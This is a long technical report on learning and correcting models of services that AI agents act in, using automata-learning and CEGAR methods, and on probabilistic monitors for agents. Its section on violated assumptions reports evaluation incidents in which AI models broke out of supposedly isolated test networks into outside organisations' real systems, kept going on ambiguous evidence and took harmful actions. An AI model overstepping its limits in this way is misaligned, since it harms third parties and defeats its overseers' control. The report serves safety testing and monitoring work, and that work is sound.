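A deterministic model predicts exactly one output sequence for each input sequence, so when a prediction is wrong, the model includes behaviour that the real service lacks and misses behaviour that it has. For the inputs large, small and balance, the trace with "ok, refused, 1" is in the sandbox's set M but not in the real set R, and the trace with "timeout, ok, 2" is in R but not in M. Correcting the model removes the first trace and adds the second.

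A spurious counterexample in CEGAR, by contrast, only tells the tool what to remove.

Angluin also defines queries that detect only one kind of error. A superset query checks whether the hypothesis contains all of the target's behaviour, and a counterexample is a behaviour that the hypothesis omits. A subset query checks whether the target contains all of the hypothesis's behaviour, and a counterexample is a behaviour that the hypothesis wrongly includes. An equivalence query checks for both errors, but one observation can correct both only if the service is deterministic. If the service's responses are random, observing a timeout proves that timeouts are possible, but not that "ok" is impossible.

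### How many queries learning takes

Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct model, k the number of inputs and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so there can be at most n − 1 counterexamples. In the original L*, each one also adds up to m rows, each with k extensions. With up to about n columns, the table can grow to the order of kmn² cells. Most of these rows may describe states already in the model. A deployment trace used as a counterexample can easily be hundreds of steps long.

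Later algorithms remove this redundancy. Rivest and Schapire's version adds one row per counterexample and finds it by binary search. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, which replaces the table with a tree of all the observed sequences. The learner looks for nodes in the tree that are "apart", meaning that the same inputs produced different outputs from each. Nodes that are apart must be different states. The learner treats a set of nodes that are all apart from one another as the known states, and examines their immediate successors. If a successor is apart from every known state, it becomes a new one. If it could still be either of two known states, the learner sends the sequence that separates those two, which rules out at least one of them.

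Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# needs O(kn² + n log m) output queries and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. The kn² term arises because the model has kn transitions, and the learner may have to compare up to n possible destinations for each. The n log m term comes from the binary search of each counterexample. The learner cuts the counterexample in half, reaches the hypothesis's state at the cut by the shortest known route, and runs the second half from there. If the outputs differ from the original trace's, the hypothesis was already in the wrong state at the cut. Otherwise the error lies in the second half. A counterexample of 1,000 steps takes about ten such queries, whereas L* would need about 1,000.

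The best earlier algorithms, such as TTT, have the same bound, but L# is simpler and combines better with testing methods. For example, it can use a sequence that separates many states at once. In the refund service, "small refund, balance" gives different outputs in all four states: "ok, 1" for an open order, "refused, 1" for a settled one, "ok, 2" for a pending one and "refused, 2" for one already paid twice. Filling a table with four upper rows takes 27 sequences on new orders. If the learner knew this separating sequence from the beginning, 12 would be enough, one for each combination of state and input.

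In practice, learning often takes far fewer queries than the bound. On models of communication protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, L# needed between kn and 4kn output queries. But when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the inputs used to test hypotheses, L# and the three other algorithms they tried had very similar totals, because testing made up most of the total.

A newer algorithm, L^λ, groups sequences that appear to lead to the same state. It uses the counterexample only to decide which group to split, and never adds the counterexample itself to its data structure. This method, called lazy partition refinement, resembles refinement in CEGAR, except that the evidence for each split comes from the real system.

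### What replaces the equivalence query

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real service, because the answer requires comparing the service with the hypothesis on infinitely many input sequences. Anyone with a description of the service complete enough to make that comparison would not need to learn the model. Testing can't fully replace the query, because for any finite set of tests there is a machine that passes them all and still differs from the hypothesis (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*). For example, a refund service that follows the four-state model for a thousand requests and then refuses everything would pass any test of up to a thousand requests.

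Testing can guarantee that the hypothesis is correct if the testers assume a limit on the number of states in the real system. Suppose the system has at most d more states than the hypothesis. In the W-method, each test has three parts: a sequence that reaches some state of the hypothesis, any sequence of up to d + 1 further inputs, and a sequence that helps to tell states apart. If the system passes every test of this form, it matches the hypothesis exactly.

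The middle part makes the test suite grow exponentially with the number of extra states, because there are k^(d+1) sequences of d + 1 inputs. This growth is unavoidable, since the extra states can be arranged like the lock, so that only one particular sequence leads to the unexpected response. For the four-state refund model, with "small refund, balance" as the last part, the suite has 13 tests for d = 0, 3,280 for d = 5 and 797,161 for d = 10. With the 809 tools of *MultiVerse* as inputs, allowing for two extra states means trying about 529 million sequences of three calls, even if each tool is always called with the same arguments.

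Testers usually run a random selection of such tests, so the guarantee no longer holds. Another approach, black-box checking, uses a safety rule to decide where to look for counterexamples.

#### Sampling and what it guarantees

Random sampling can provide a different kind of guarantee. Angluin suggested it for cases where the teacher is a human expert who can't be expected to answer equivalence queries correctly. Instead of making an equivalence query, the learner draws input sequences from a probability distribution D and compares the system's outputs with those the hypothesis predicts. Any sequence on which they differ is a counterexample. If they differ on none of the sequences drawn, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

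The result is probably approximately correct: with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted model gives a wrong prediction on at most a fraction ε of the sequences drawn from D. To achieve this, the learner replaces the i-th equivalence query with

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

samples. The derivation is short. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of sequences, the probability that all qᵢ samples miss the error is at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is at most e^(−εqᵢ). The formula makes this no larger than δ/2ⁱ. Added over all rounds, δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, so the learner can test as many hypotheses as it needs.

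With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first equivalence query takes 369 samples, and each later one takes about 69 more than the one before. The number of samples in a single query doesn't depend directly on the number of states or inputs, so sampling needs far fewer tests than the W-method for large systems.

It takes less work because its guarantee is weaker, covering only the sequences that are common under D. The two-state sandbox differs from the real service only when an open order receives a large refund. If fewer than 1% of the sampled sequences contain this case, the sandbox satisfies ε = 1%, even though it still lacks the double payment. For safety testing, the choice of D therefore matters at least as much as the number of samples, and a D that matches ordinary traffic could be a poor choice when the harm comes from unusual requests.

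### Services that respond at random

A real payment service probably times out on some large refunds and not on others. People who learn models of such systems often treat this variation as noise. They repeat each query and take the majority answer, or discard the unusual traces, as one team did when it learned models of Bluetooth devices. Fortz and colleagues describe this as the standard workaround. It makes sense when the noise comes from the test equipment, but it can be harmful for a sandbox. If 2% of large refunds time out, the majority answer is "ok" and the learned model omits the timeout.

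The alternative is to learn the probabilities. In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. A Markov decision process describes an agent's environment better, because the probabilities also depend on the action the agent chooses.

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, learns a probabilistic state machine from recorded traces, without any queries. It first arranges the traces in a tree and counts how often each branch occurs. It then merges nodes whose futures look alike. Suppose n₁ traces pass through one node and f₁ of them continue with a certain output, while the numbers for another node are n₂ and f₂. Alergia keeps the nodes separate if

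|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for any output, where α sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it compares their successors in the same way, and it merges the nodes if it finds no difference there either. The probabilities of the final model are the observed frequencies.

This test needs a lot of data to detect small differences. Suppose refunds time out 2% of the time in one state and 6% in another, and α = 0.05. With 100 observations of each state, Alergia merges the two unless their observed frequencies differ by more than 27 percentage points. Detecting a four-point difference takes about 4,600 observations of each. With too few traces, Alergia tends to produce a model that is too simple, which is also a fault of handwritten sandboxes.

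Alergia is guaranteed to converge in the limit. As the number of traces grows without bound, with probability 1 the learned model eventually settles on the correct states and transitions, and its probabilities approach the true ones. This requires that a finite machine of the right kind produced the traces and did not change while producing them. For a decision process, the traces must also continue to cover every action in every reachable state as more are collected. The theorem doesn't specify how many traces are enough, so it can't be used to tell whether a model learned from a million traces is already correct.

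Learners based on L* choose which actions to try, so unlike Alergia, they can direct queries to states that ordinary traffic seldom reaches. Tappler and colleagues extended L* to Markov decision processes by repeating queries, recording how often each output occurs, and comparing the rows of its observation table statistically instead of requiring them to be identical.

The method covers only deterministic decision processes, in which the input and the observed output together determine the next state. Ambiguous timeouts make this assumption hard to meet, because the payment may or may not have gone through. If a balance request shows which happened, the model can use a single state for "outcome unknown". But if payments can commit late, a balance of 0 only makes it less likely that the payment is still pending. Each further 0 changes that probability again, so an exact deterministic model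 may need infinitely many states.

Fortz and colleagues also point out that the learned probabilities are fractions of observed counts, with no confidence intervals. If 3 of 100 refunds time out, the model records a probability of 3%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A probabilistic model checker that treats the 3% as exact could then prove that a service stays within a limit that it actually exceeds. Fortz and colleagues list as an open challenge the approximate learning of such systems with probably-approximately-correct guarantees.

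### Using what engineers already know

Kruger and colleagues use knowledge about errors to reduce the number of queries needed to learn a model. They consider systems in which errors are permanent. For instance, once a network connection has closed, every further message gets an error. The learner can therefore end each input sequence at the first error. It can reduce queries further with a reference, which describes the input sequences that do not lead to errors. A reference is sound if every sequence it excludes produces an error, and complete if it excludes all such sequences. With a sound reference, the learner can skip the excluded sequences.

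A reference can greatly reduce the number of symbols the learner has to send. One test involved a component of a chip-making machine with 115 states and 72 inputs. With a sound and complete reference, the learner found the whole model after sending 8,368 symbols on average, counting each input and each reset. Plain L# had found only 27 states when it passed the limit of a million symbols, and a version given only the information that errors are permanent had found 73. This is close to a best case, however, because Kruger and colleagues extracted the reference from the finished model. They say that nobody could realistically obtain such a reference for these components.

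Their experiments on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, are closer to what a sandbox builder could do. These are the results for the largest of the 18 TLS models, with 14 states and 11 inputs:

| What the learner knew, besides that errors are permanent | Mean symbols | Median symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 185,493 | 30,570 |
| A reference written by ChatGPT from the standard, used as a hint | 16,148 | 15,140 |
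| A reference learned from random traces, used as a hint | 11,842 | 11,964 |
| A cautious reference written by experts from the standard, taken as true | 5,251 | 5,172 |
| A sound and complete reference, taken as true | 512 | 469 |

The medians are the fairer comparison, since a few very long runs raise the first mean. By median, the experts' reference reduced the effort of learning to about a sixth. The smaller TLS models took little effort to learn with or without it.

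Errors in a reference model are dangerous if the learner assumes the model is sound. When Kruger and colleagues altered four transitions in correct references, the learner that assumes soundness produced a wrong model in 55.6% of runs. With references learned from random traces, it produced a wrong model in 87.1% of runs. It never reported a problem. Unsound references are also common. Only 5 of the 18 references learned from traces were sound, and only 2 of the 18 from ChatGPT. A different learner, which used references only to decide which queries to try first, found the correct model every time. An existing sandbox seems best used in this second way, as a source of hints to check against the real service.

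The assumption about permanent errors needs the same caution. Suppose the builders of the refund sandbox declare "timeout" to be a permanent error. The learner and the tests that stand in for equivalence queries would then end every sequence at the first timeout, so neither would send the second refund request that the real service pays. In the learned model, an order that timed out once would time out on every later request. Kruger and colleagues leave recoverable errors to future work.

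## How does a deployment trace become a correction to the model?

L* can use a deployment trace once somebody has noticed that it contradicts the model and has passed it to the learner. Contradictions are hard to notice on a busy service, where they may lie deep in a log that mixes many customers' traffic. In *Never-Stop Learning* (2012), Bertolino, Calabrò and colleagues proposed automating this work. They wanted to connect networked systems whose makers supply no models. A learned model of such a system may be wrong from the start, and even a correct one becomes outdated when the system changes. Their method therefore keeps monitoring the system after learning has finished and starts learning again at every contradiction.

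### Never-stop learning

The proposal has four steps:

1. A monitor records the live system's interactions and groups those that belong together.
2. A state tracker retraces the recorded steps on the current model. As long as some state of the model can explain them, nothing happens.
3. If no state can, another component follows the trace through the model to the first step where the two differ, and turns the trace into a counterexample.
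4. The learner uses the counterexample to ask new queries and build a better model, which the tracker then uses.

For the refund service, grouping means separating the log by order, since the model describes a single order. Suppose the monitor starts recording an order partway through. It records a balance of 1, and then a small refund with the response "ok". In the two-state sandbox, only settled orders have a balance of 1, and refunds on settled orders are rejected. No state explains both responses, so the tracker can detect that the model is wrong without the order's earlier history. But the learner needs a counterexample that starts with a new order, so it can use this trace only if the log also contains the earlier large refund.

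Grouping can also hide a cause. If the service limited total refunds per day, its response on one order would depend on the others, and the separated traces would look random.

When the article appeared, the implementation was still under way in CONNECT, a European research project that used LearnLib, a library of learning algorithms, and a monitoring system called GLIMPSE. The article describes how the two would work together but reports no measurements. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025), in *LearnLib*, give a worked example of the same idea. Their code learns a first model and then starts the monitor in a single line. They leave out the monitor, calling that phase "a purely technical issue", because a learner accepts counterexamples from a monitor just as it accepts them from a test. That is true of the interface between the learner and the monitor, but neither publication tests whether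 a monitor can extract complete and correctly grouped traces from a busy service.

### Very long traces

A monitor may detect a problem only after days of operation, so its counterexamples can be extremely long. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) uses a small example to show why this length is a problem. A program can open, read and close a file, but it can write to the file only if it first switched the file to read-write mode while the file was closed. The switch has no immediate effect, so a learner can easily miss it. Eventually, the monitor records a trace of 15 steps that ends in a successful write. Only three of the steps matter: switching the mode, opening the file and writing to it. The other twelve are routine opening, reading and closing, some before the switch and some after it.

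Most earlier algorithms store a long piece of the trace and reuse it in later queries. L* keeps every prefix of the trace, while others keep one long prefix or suffix. Because the important step is in the middle, both prefixes and suffixes contain routine steps, which the learner keeps repeating although they provide no new information.

TTT stores a long ending only temporarily. It arranges the known states as the leaves of a tree and puts a short test sequence at each branching point. To identify the state a sequence leads to, the learner runs the root's test after that sequence, follows the branch that matches the output, and repeats this at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. When a counterexample shows that one leaf contains two states, TTT first separates them with the long ending. It then looks for a single input that leads the two to states the tree already separates, and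 replaces the long ending with that input followed by the existing short test. In the file example, "write" already separates writable open files from non-writable ones, so the new test for closed files is "open, write". TTT ends up storing exactly the same data as if the monitor had supplied only the three important steps.

Isberner and colleagues tested this on models of a scheduler (97 states), a mutual exclusion algorithm (50 states) and a telephone system (664 states). To imitate monitoring, they generated random traces of up to 3,000 steps (2,000 for the telephone system) and used those that contradicted the current model. L* and similar algorithms ran out of memory on long traces. TTT needed the fewest queries on all three systems. The differences were greatest in the total number of inputs sent, which is the better measure of the work involved when each input is a call to a real service.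 On the telephone system, the algorithm most closely related to TTT sent up to 60 times as many inputs as TTT. With traces of 2,000 steps, an older tree-based algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani sent 670 times as many, and Rivest and Schapire's algorithm sent up to 1,100 times as many.

The mutual exclusion algorithm was an exception. With traces of 800 steps or more, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm sent fewer inputs than TTT, and at 3,000 steps TTT sent about 4.5 times as many. The mutual exclusion model has very few loops, so its long traces contain little repetition to remove. Agents' traffic is probably more like the file example, with the same few calls repeated many times, but Isberner and colleagues left larger studies with real monitoring to future work.

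### Starting from an outdated model

A sandbox with one wrong response usually has many correct ones, and relearning those from scratch would be wasteful. In *Adaptive Model Checking* (2006), Groce, Peled and Yannakakis developed a method for models that are partly right but inaccurate, either because their builders made a mistake or because the system has since changed. The method first checks a safety rule on the old model. If it finds a violation, it runs the sequence that produced the violation on the real system. If the violation also occurs there, it is a real failure and the search ends. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample to the model, and the method begins learning a corrected one.

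The learner is a version of L* that starts with a table filled in from the old model. Groce and colleagues fill the rows with a route to each state of the old model, and the columns with the sequences that distinguished those states. Like the references that Kruger and colleagues used as hints, the old model is used only to choose queries, so its mistakes can lead to unnecessary queries but can't make the new model wrong. If the old model is correct, starting with either the routes or the separating sequences is enough for the learner to reconstruct it without equivalence testing.

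The experiments used two versions of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent between computer memories. Groce and colleagues altered the models, chose two rules that the systems violate, and compared learning from scratch with learning from the altered model:

| System and rule | From scratch: time | From scratch: states learned | From the old model: time | From the old model: states learned |
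|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states, rule 1 | 1,234 s | 258 | 195 s | 489 |
| 529 states, rule 2 | 934 s | 174 | 198 s | 489 |
| 136 states, rule 1 | 913 s | 79 | 7 s | 134 |
| 136 states, rule 2 | 13,917 s | 108 | 7 s | 134 |

(The paper's text says that learning from scratch was 2.2 to 100 times slower, but the last row is a factor of nearly 2,000.)

Starting from the old model was faster and gave a more complete result, but learning from scratch found violations that were shorter and easier to understand. This is because it stops at the first real violation, often while its model is still small. For rule 1 on the larger system, the failing sequence had 90 steps when learning from scratch and 211 when starting from the old model.

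How much the old model helps depends on what has changed. If the service has dropped a response, the learner detects the change as soon as it tries the corresponding input. If an input now leads to a different known state, the old separating sequences usually identify that state. New states are harder to identify because the old sequences were not chosen to distinguish them. In the refund example, a balance request separates the sandbox's open and settled orders but can't reveal the pending state.

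In the worst case that Groce and colleagues describe, a system works as before but now requires a security code at the start, so every stored route fails at its first step. Online services often change in this way, for instance when a payment provider adds a confirmation step. The version of L# in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) should cope better. It compares each newly found state with the states of the old model and uses the old model as a guide wherever two of them agree on most inputs. The state after the security code would match the old initial state. *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) also avoids restarting after a change, but its algorithm assumes that the learner knows when each change happens. An agent's operators often don't know this, because outside providers can change a service without telling them.

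Groce and colleagues point out that a partly learned model, unlike the abstract model in CEGAR, is not an over-approximation of the real system. A rule that holds in the model may still fail in the system, so passing the check doesn't prove that the rule holds in the system until the two are equivalent. But a violation found in the model is a real failure as soon as the system reproduces it. A partly corrected sandbox can therefore reveal real failures long before anyone can use it to rule them out.

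### Two different inputs with the same name

All of these methods fail if the model's vocabulary can't express the difference. L*, for example, can't handle a single input called "refund" that returns "ok" on one new order and "timeout" on another. Adding states to the model won't help, because both orders were new. The apparent randomness is a sign that "refund" covers two kinds of input.

Learning tools used to stop when this happened. LearnLib would crash, and researchers would correct the categories by hand and start again. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues automated the correction for one class of systems in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2012), using Tomte, the tool mentioned in the previous section.

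Tomte places a component called a mapper between the learner and the system. The mapper translates the learner's abstract inputs into real ones, and the system's real outputs into abstract ones. It can also store earlier values. In one example, it stores the name and password each user registers, and presents every login attempt to the learner as either "correct login" or "wrong login". The learner then has only four inputs, whatever names and passwords people choose.

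Let P be the real service, α(P) the service as it appears through the mapper, H the learned model, and γ(H) that model translated back into real inputs and outputs. Write X ≤ Y if Y allows everything that X can do. Aarts and colleagues prove that

if α(P) ≤ H, then P ≤ γ(H).

Even with a coarse mapper, a model that includes every response observed through the mapper over-approximates the real service. For refunds, this model is the permissive sandbox, where any refund may time out, which causes false alarms about small refunds. Deterministic learners like L* can't produce such a model, so they need a finer mapper.

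Tomte begins with the coarsest mapper, which ignores all values. It uses a new value every time during learning, but draws values from a small range during testing, so some repeat. When a test contradicts the model, either the model or the mapper could be wrong. To find out which, Tomte reruns the test, using new values in place of any repeated ones that the mapper doesn't yet track. If the result is the same, the repetition was irrelevant and the model is wrong, so the learner receives the counterexample. If the result changes, the mapper is too coarse. Tomte then replaces the repeated values one at a time until it finds two whose equality matters, adds a check for that equality to the mapper, and restarts the learner.

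Aarts and colleagues tested Tomte on eight systems and confirmed with a separate tool that every learned model was equivalent to the original. For a protocol that sets up internet calls, Tomte needed two refinements and about 1,250 queries to learn a model with 14 states. In the login example, Tomte's refinement led to 7 inputs. Distinguishing every possible equality from the beginning would have required 164, and LearnLib's performance suffered badly above 20.

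However, Tomte can only test whether values are equal, and it stores only the first and last value of each parameter. In the refund service, it could infer that a refund must have the same order number as an earlier payment, but not that the threshold is 500. Checking whether an amount equals an earlier amount or a known constant doesn't put 499 and 501 in different categories.

#### Splitting a category by its behaviour

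*Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) describes a method that could separate the two kinds of refund. The learner chooses one real input to represent each category, such as a refund of 20 for all refunds, and uses only these representatives in its queries. Because the amount never varies, the service never appears random during learning. The problem appears only when a counterexample contains other amounts.

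Suppose a deployment trace is "balance, refund 800, refund 30", and the last response is "ok". The method replaces the inputs with their representatives from left to right and reruns the sequence after each replacement. The balance request represents itself. Replacing 800 with 20 changes the last response to "refused", because the first refund now settles the order. The category containing 800 and 20 must therefore be split. The sequence that separates them ("balance", then the refund in question, then "refund 30") is called a witness, and it can classify any other amount. For example, 499 belongs with 20 because the last response is "refused", while 501 belongs with 800 because the last response is "ok".

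If equivalence queries always received correct answers and the procedure ended, it would produce the coarsest categories under which the service is deterministic. It can end only if a finite number of categories is enough. Howar and colleagues say that without perfect answers the method is "neither sound nor complete", like automata learning in general.

To use the result in a sandbox, engineers have to turn the examples into a rule. The witness classifies an amount only by running it on the real service, while a sandbox must predict the response to amounts that nobody has tried. If the engineers assume a single threshold, they can find it between 20 and 800 by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about ten queries for whole amounts. But the examples don't establish that there is only one threshold, and the service might also treat refunds over 5,000 differently.

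The two methods have different limits. Aarts and colleagues note that the categories of Howar and colleagues can't depend on what happened earlier. They could capture "over 500" but not "the same amount as the original payment", whereas Tomte could capture the latter. LearnLib now includes the method of Howar and colleagues, while Tomte's latest release dates from 2016. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) describes a later method that lets the categories differ from state to state. This suits the refund service, where the size of a refund matters only while the order is open.

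### Finding the cause of a discrepancy

A discrepancy can come from a coarse category, but the sandbox may also lack a condition, the service or the agent may have changed, or the log may be wrong. Each cause needs a different correction, and giving the learner a trace with a faulty entry would add an error to the model. The following procedure combines the tests above with ordinary debugging, and its first two steps don't interact with the real service.

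1. Compare the agent's log with the service's own records, such as its list of payments. Lost entries, entries in the wrong order and mixed-up customers can all produce a discrepancy that never happened. If the corrected trace fits the model, the log was faulty.
2. Send the trace's inputs to the sandbox without the agent. If the sandbox gives the recorded responses, its model of the service is right, and the surprise came from the agent's choice of actions. The agent may have a new version or new instructions, or it may have met a task that the tests lacked. The remedy is another test, and the environment can stay as it is.
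3. Run some older traces on the service that the model used to predict correctly. If they now have different results, the service has changed, and the learner must check its stored answers again. If they agree, the model was probably wrong from the beginning, though a change in a part that these traces never reach would look the same.
4. Repeat the new trace exactly, several times, on new orders. If the responses vary although all the recorded inputs are the same, they depend on chance or on a condition that nobody recorded, such as the time of day or other customers' requests. Record more details before changing the model. If no pattern appears, the sandbox needs a response with a probability.
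5. If the responses are stable, replace the inputs with their representatives one by one. A change in the output means that a category is too coarse. If the output never changes, the sandbox lacks a state or a response, and the learner can use the trace as a counterexample.

A mismatch between a trace and the sandbox can have several causes. In the refund example, the log is correct and the timeout recurs, but the sandbox doesn't reproduce it. Older traces still fit. Changing the refund amount from 800 to 20 removes the timeout, so the category "refund" must be split by amount. That split doesn't add the missing pending state, which the learner finds only by querying what happens after the timeout. The engineers should therefore keep correcting the sandbox until it predicts the whole trace.

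Step 4 is the least reliable. A rare fault may not recur in a few repetitions, and the engineers could then mistake a real condition for an error in the log. If nobody can reproduce a discrepancy, keeping it on a list of open cases seems safer than discarding it.

### Where to ask the follow-up queries

Every method in this section needs answers that the original trace doesn't contain. Engineers can get them from the live service, from a copy of it, or from stored logs.

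The live service gives the most reliable answers, but querying it has real effects. Learning the four-state refund model means paying some orders twice on purpose, and testing refunds over 500 requires a real payment of more than 500. The learner also needs a new order for each sequence, and the provider may block an account that makes hundreds of strange requests. But an automata learner sends only inputs from a fixed list, so people can review the list in advance and remove anything dangerous.

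Letting an agent explore the live environment is riskier. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The test began on July 25. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

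A copy avoids most of these effects. Frohme and colleagues run several local instances of an application and query them in parallel, which also saves time. This works for software that the engineers can install themselves, but the copy of an outside service is usually the provider's own test version, which may have the same gaps as the sandbox. Paddle's sandbox, for example, approves refunds automatically, so it would give the wrong answer about how long a refund waits for approval. A language model that imitates tools, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, can answer any query, but its answers are predictions of what the real tool would return.

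Using stored logs has no side effects apart from the risk to customers' privacy, but the logs contain only the service's responses to requests that agents happened to make. The deployment trace in the previous section filled three of the fifteen cells in the learner's table. More logs would fill more cells, but perhaps not the important ones, because the agent chose the inputs. If every deployed agent checks the balance after a timeout and stops, no log will show that the service would have paid again if the agent had retried. Logs from careful agents therefore contain less information about how the service responds to careless ones. Logged responses can also be wrong now if the service has changed since they were recorded.

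A sensible order is to search the logs first, then run the remaining queries on a copy, and finally use the live service to repeat the few that determine whether a safety rule holds. For those, the engineers can use their own accounts and money and ask the provider for permission.

### A search for violated assumptions

In July 2026, a search of old traces showed that some test environments assumed to be sealed off from the internet were not. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its own records for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet during supposedly isolated tests. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in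 which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

The tests required a model to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. Here the sandbox was the real system, and its specification was the faulty model. In one case a second assumption also failed. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had invented a name for the fictional target company, but their check for existing companies missed a little-known website with that name.

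The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the evidence had been in the records for months. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking exercise also look suspicious by design, so a monitor that searches for suspicious behaviour raises alarms throughout them.

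Comparing the traces with the specification would have been simpler, because no one has to judge whether the agent's behaviour was appropriate. The specification "No address outside the test network ever responds" is a model with a single state, and the first response from an outside address contradicts it. Anthropic's review similarly concluded that checking all routes to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

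The search also relied on an assumption about which runs could have had internet access. In August, Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, when it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

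Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had said they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had drawn too strong a conclusion from those statements. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its trace and edited the evidence it saw, much as Howar and colleagues replace one input at a time. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. So both the environment and the model needed correcting, and sealing the environment would not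 have corrected the model.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first found signs of internet access. It later added monitors that can block actions during a run, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Irregular disabled the evaluation and plans to agree in writing with its customers on each test's set-up and assumptions. It also wants to recheck its environments before every run, because a sandbox that nobody has edited can still become wrong if somebody registers a fictional company's name as a real website.

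Anthropic also used the discrepancy to design a new test. Its earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so it built a simulation that did. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That statement was true in this test, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

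## What has been built for language-model agents so far?

Since 2025, researchers have applied ideas from automata learning and CEGAR to language-model agents. Most of the resulting systems model an agent's behavior in order to monitor it and intervene before the agent does harm. Correcting a sandbox requires a model of the environment instead. The same traces contain evidence for both models, since every step records the agent's action and the environment's response. How much this work could help correct sandboxes therefore depends on how each system defines its states and what it uses as ground truth.

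### Monitors with states defined by hand

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov decision process while an agent works. A developer lists the states, the actions and the properties to check in a configuration file. For RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, the states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The monitor counts the transitions between states and regularly passes the resulting model to a probabilistic model checker, which computes figures such as the highest possible probability of a successful fix. Koohestani presents this as a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

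*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain to predict whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state. Each state in the chain combines predicates about the agent and its surroundings, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". People must write these predicates, define which states are unsafe, rule out impossible transitions and set the probability at which ProbGuard intervenes. For household tasks, the predicates and transition rules took about 200 lines of code.

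ProbGuard doesn't treat a transition as impossible just because it is missing from the traces. It estimates the probability of going from state i to state j as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times this transition occurred, nᵢ is the number of all transitions from i, and kᵢ is the number of destinations that the rules allow. If a state has three allowed destinations and 30 recorded transitions, a destination that never occurred still gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only transitions between states that somebody has already described. If no predicate mentions timeouts, the model has no place for them.

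In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent of predicted risks, the rate fell to 14.1%, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 traces. They would have needed between 530 and 100,000 traces to guarantee with 95% confidence that a predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant. ProbGuard collects all its traces before deployment and does not update the model afterwards, so a discrepancy in real use would not change the model.

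### TriCEGAR: learning the states from traces

In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) set out to replace AgentGuard's handwritten states with states learned from traces. At each tool call, their program saves the values of variables describing the agent's goal, checks and current situation. It then sorts these snapshots with a predicate tree. Each branching point is a yes-or-no condition on one variable, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold or a list is empty. The leaves are the abstract states.

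The program chooses the conditions that best predict the agent's next action. Let Q be a set of snapshots and p_c the fraction of them that action c follows. The entropy of Q, which measures how uncertain the next action is, is

H(Q) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c.

It is zero if the same action follows every snapshot. A condition π divides Q into Q₀, where it is false, and Q₁, where it is true. Its information gain is the resulting reduction in entropy:

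IG(Q, π) = H(Q) − (|Q₀|/|Q|) H(Q₀) − (|Q₁|/|Q|) H(Q₁).

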